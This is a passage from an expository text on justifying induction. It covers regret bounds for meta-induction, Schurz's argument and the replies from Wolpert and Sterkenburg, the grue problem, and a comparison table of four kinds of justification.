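With ten methods, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and at most about 0.003 after a million. A version with exponential weights, tuned to a number of rounds known in advance, lowers the bound to $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$ per round, or 0.034 for 1,000 rounds. This bound resembles the finite-class bound, but it holds for every sequence of outcomes, whatever their source.

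Schurz's justification of induction has an a priori step, which relies on the theorem, and an empirical step, which relies on a track record.

1. In the long run, meta-induction does at least as well as every method available to it, whatever happens.
2. So it is reasonable to follow methods with good records.
3. Ordinary induction, as in science, has so far had a much better record than its rivals.
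4. So it is reasonable to follow ordinary induction.

Schurz avoids the circle that Hume described because his reason for following successful methods is a mathematical result.

Wolpert replied in a paper on what his theorems imply for meta-induction. Averaged over all sequences, meta-induction has the same expected loss as any other method. He grants that it has a real advantage, but says the advantage lies in how its errors relate to those of other methods, not in how many errors to expect.

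A small example shows how both can be right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Suppose there are only three mornings and two methods, "always tasty" and "never tasty", and the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome. Over the eight possible sequences, the two methods and the meta-inductivist each have an average total loss of 1.5. But if the oatmeal is never tasty, the total loss of "always tasty" is 3 higher than that of "never tasty". The meta-inductivist's total loss never exceeds that of the better method by more than 1, whatever the sequence.

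As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Schurz objects that weighting all infinite sequences equally makes it certain in advance that ones and zeros will be equally common and that no computer could generate the sequence. Wolpert objects that Schurz's preferred prior, which treats all frequencies as equally likely, contradicts much experimental evidence in physics. The regret bound uses neither prior, so this dispute doesn't affect it. But the bound gives no reason to expect accurate predictions if every available method is bad.

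Sterkenburg has raised two further problems. First, Schurz's argument only justifies following induction for now, because the meta-inductivist would switch to astrology if astrology came to have the better track record. Schurz can accept this, since advice based on track records should change when they do. Second, the theorem compares the meta-inductivist with a fixed pool of methods, while people keep inventing new ones.

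Schurz replies that new methods can be added to the pool. The proof above supports him, because a new method can start with a regret of zero, and the sum of squares still grows each round by at most the number of methods present. Average regret therefore tends to zero if the number of methods grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The choice of pool matters even before a method has failed. Up to time $t$, a method that predicts green emeralds and one that predicts grue emeralds have identical records. If the pool contains only these two, the meta-inductivist gives the first emerald after $t$ a 50% chance of being green. There is also a version of grue for every other possible date. A pool that leaves out most of these versions already has an inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't justify.

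| Justification | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Does it select a particular bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to a model | A class chosen by the user, and one source for old and new cases | Nearly the lowest error in the class, given enough examples | No, the user supplies it |
| Relative to accurate prediction | The same, with the class and its divisions chosen before seeing the data | A smaller gap between training error and true error for smaller classes | Only small classes over large ones of the user's choosing |
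| Relative to the fewest changes of mind | A fixed question and the goal of eventually answering it correctly | No avoidable changes of mind | Yes, but a different question can select the opposite one |
| Relative to rival methods | A limited pool of methods, and feedback after every prediction | Average loss close to that of the best method in the pool | Only once the methods' records differ |
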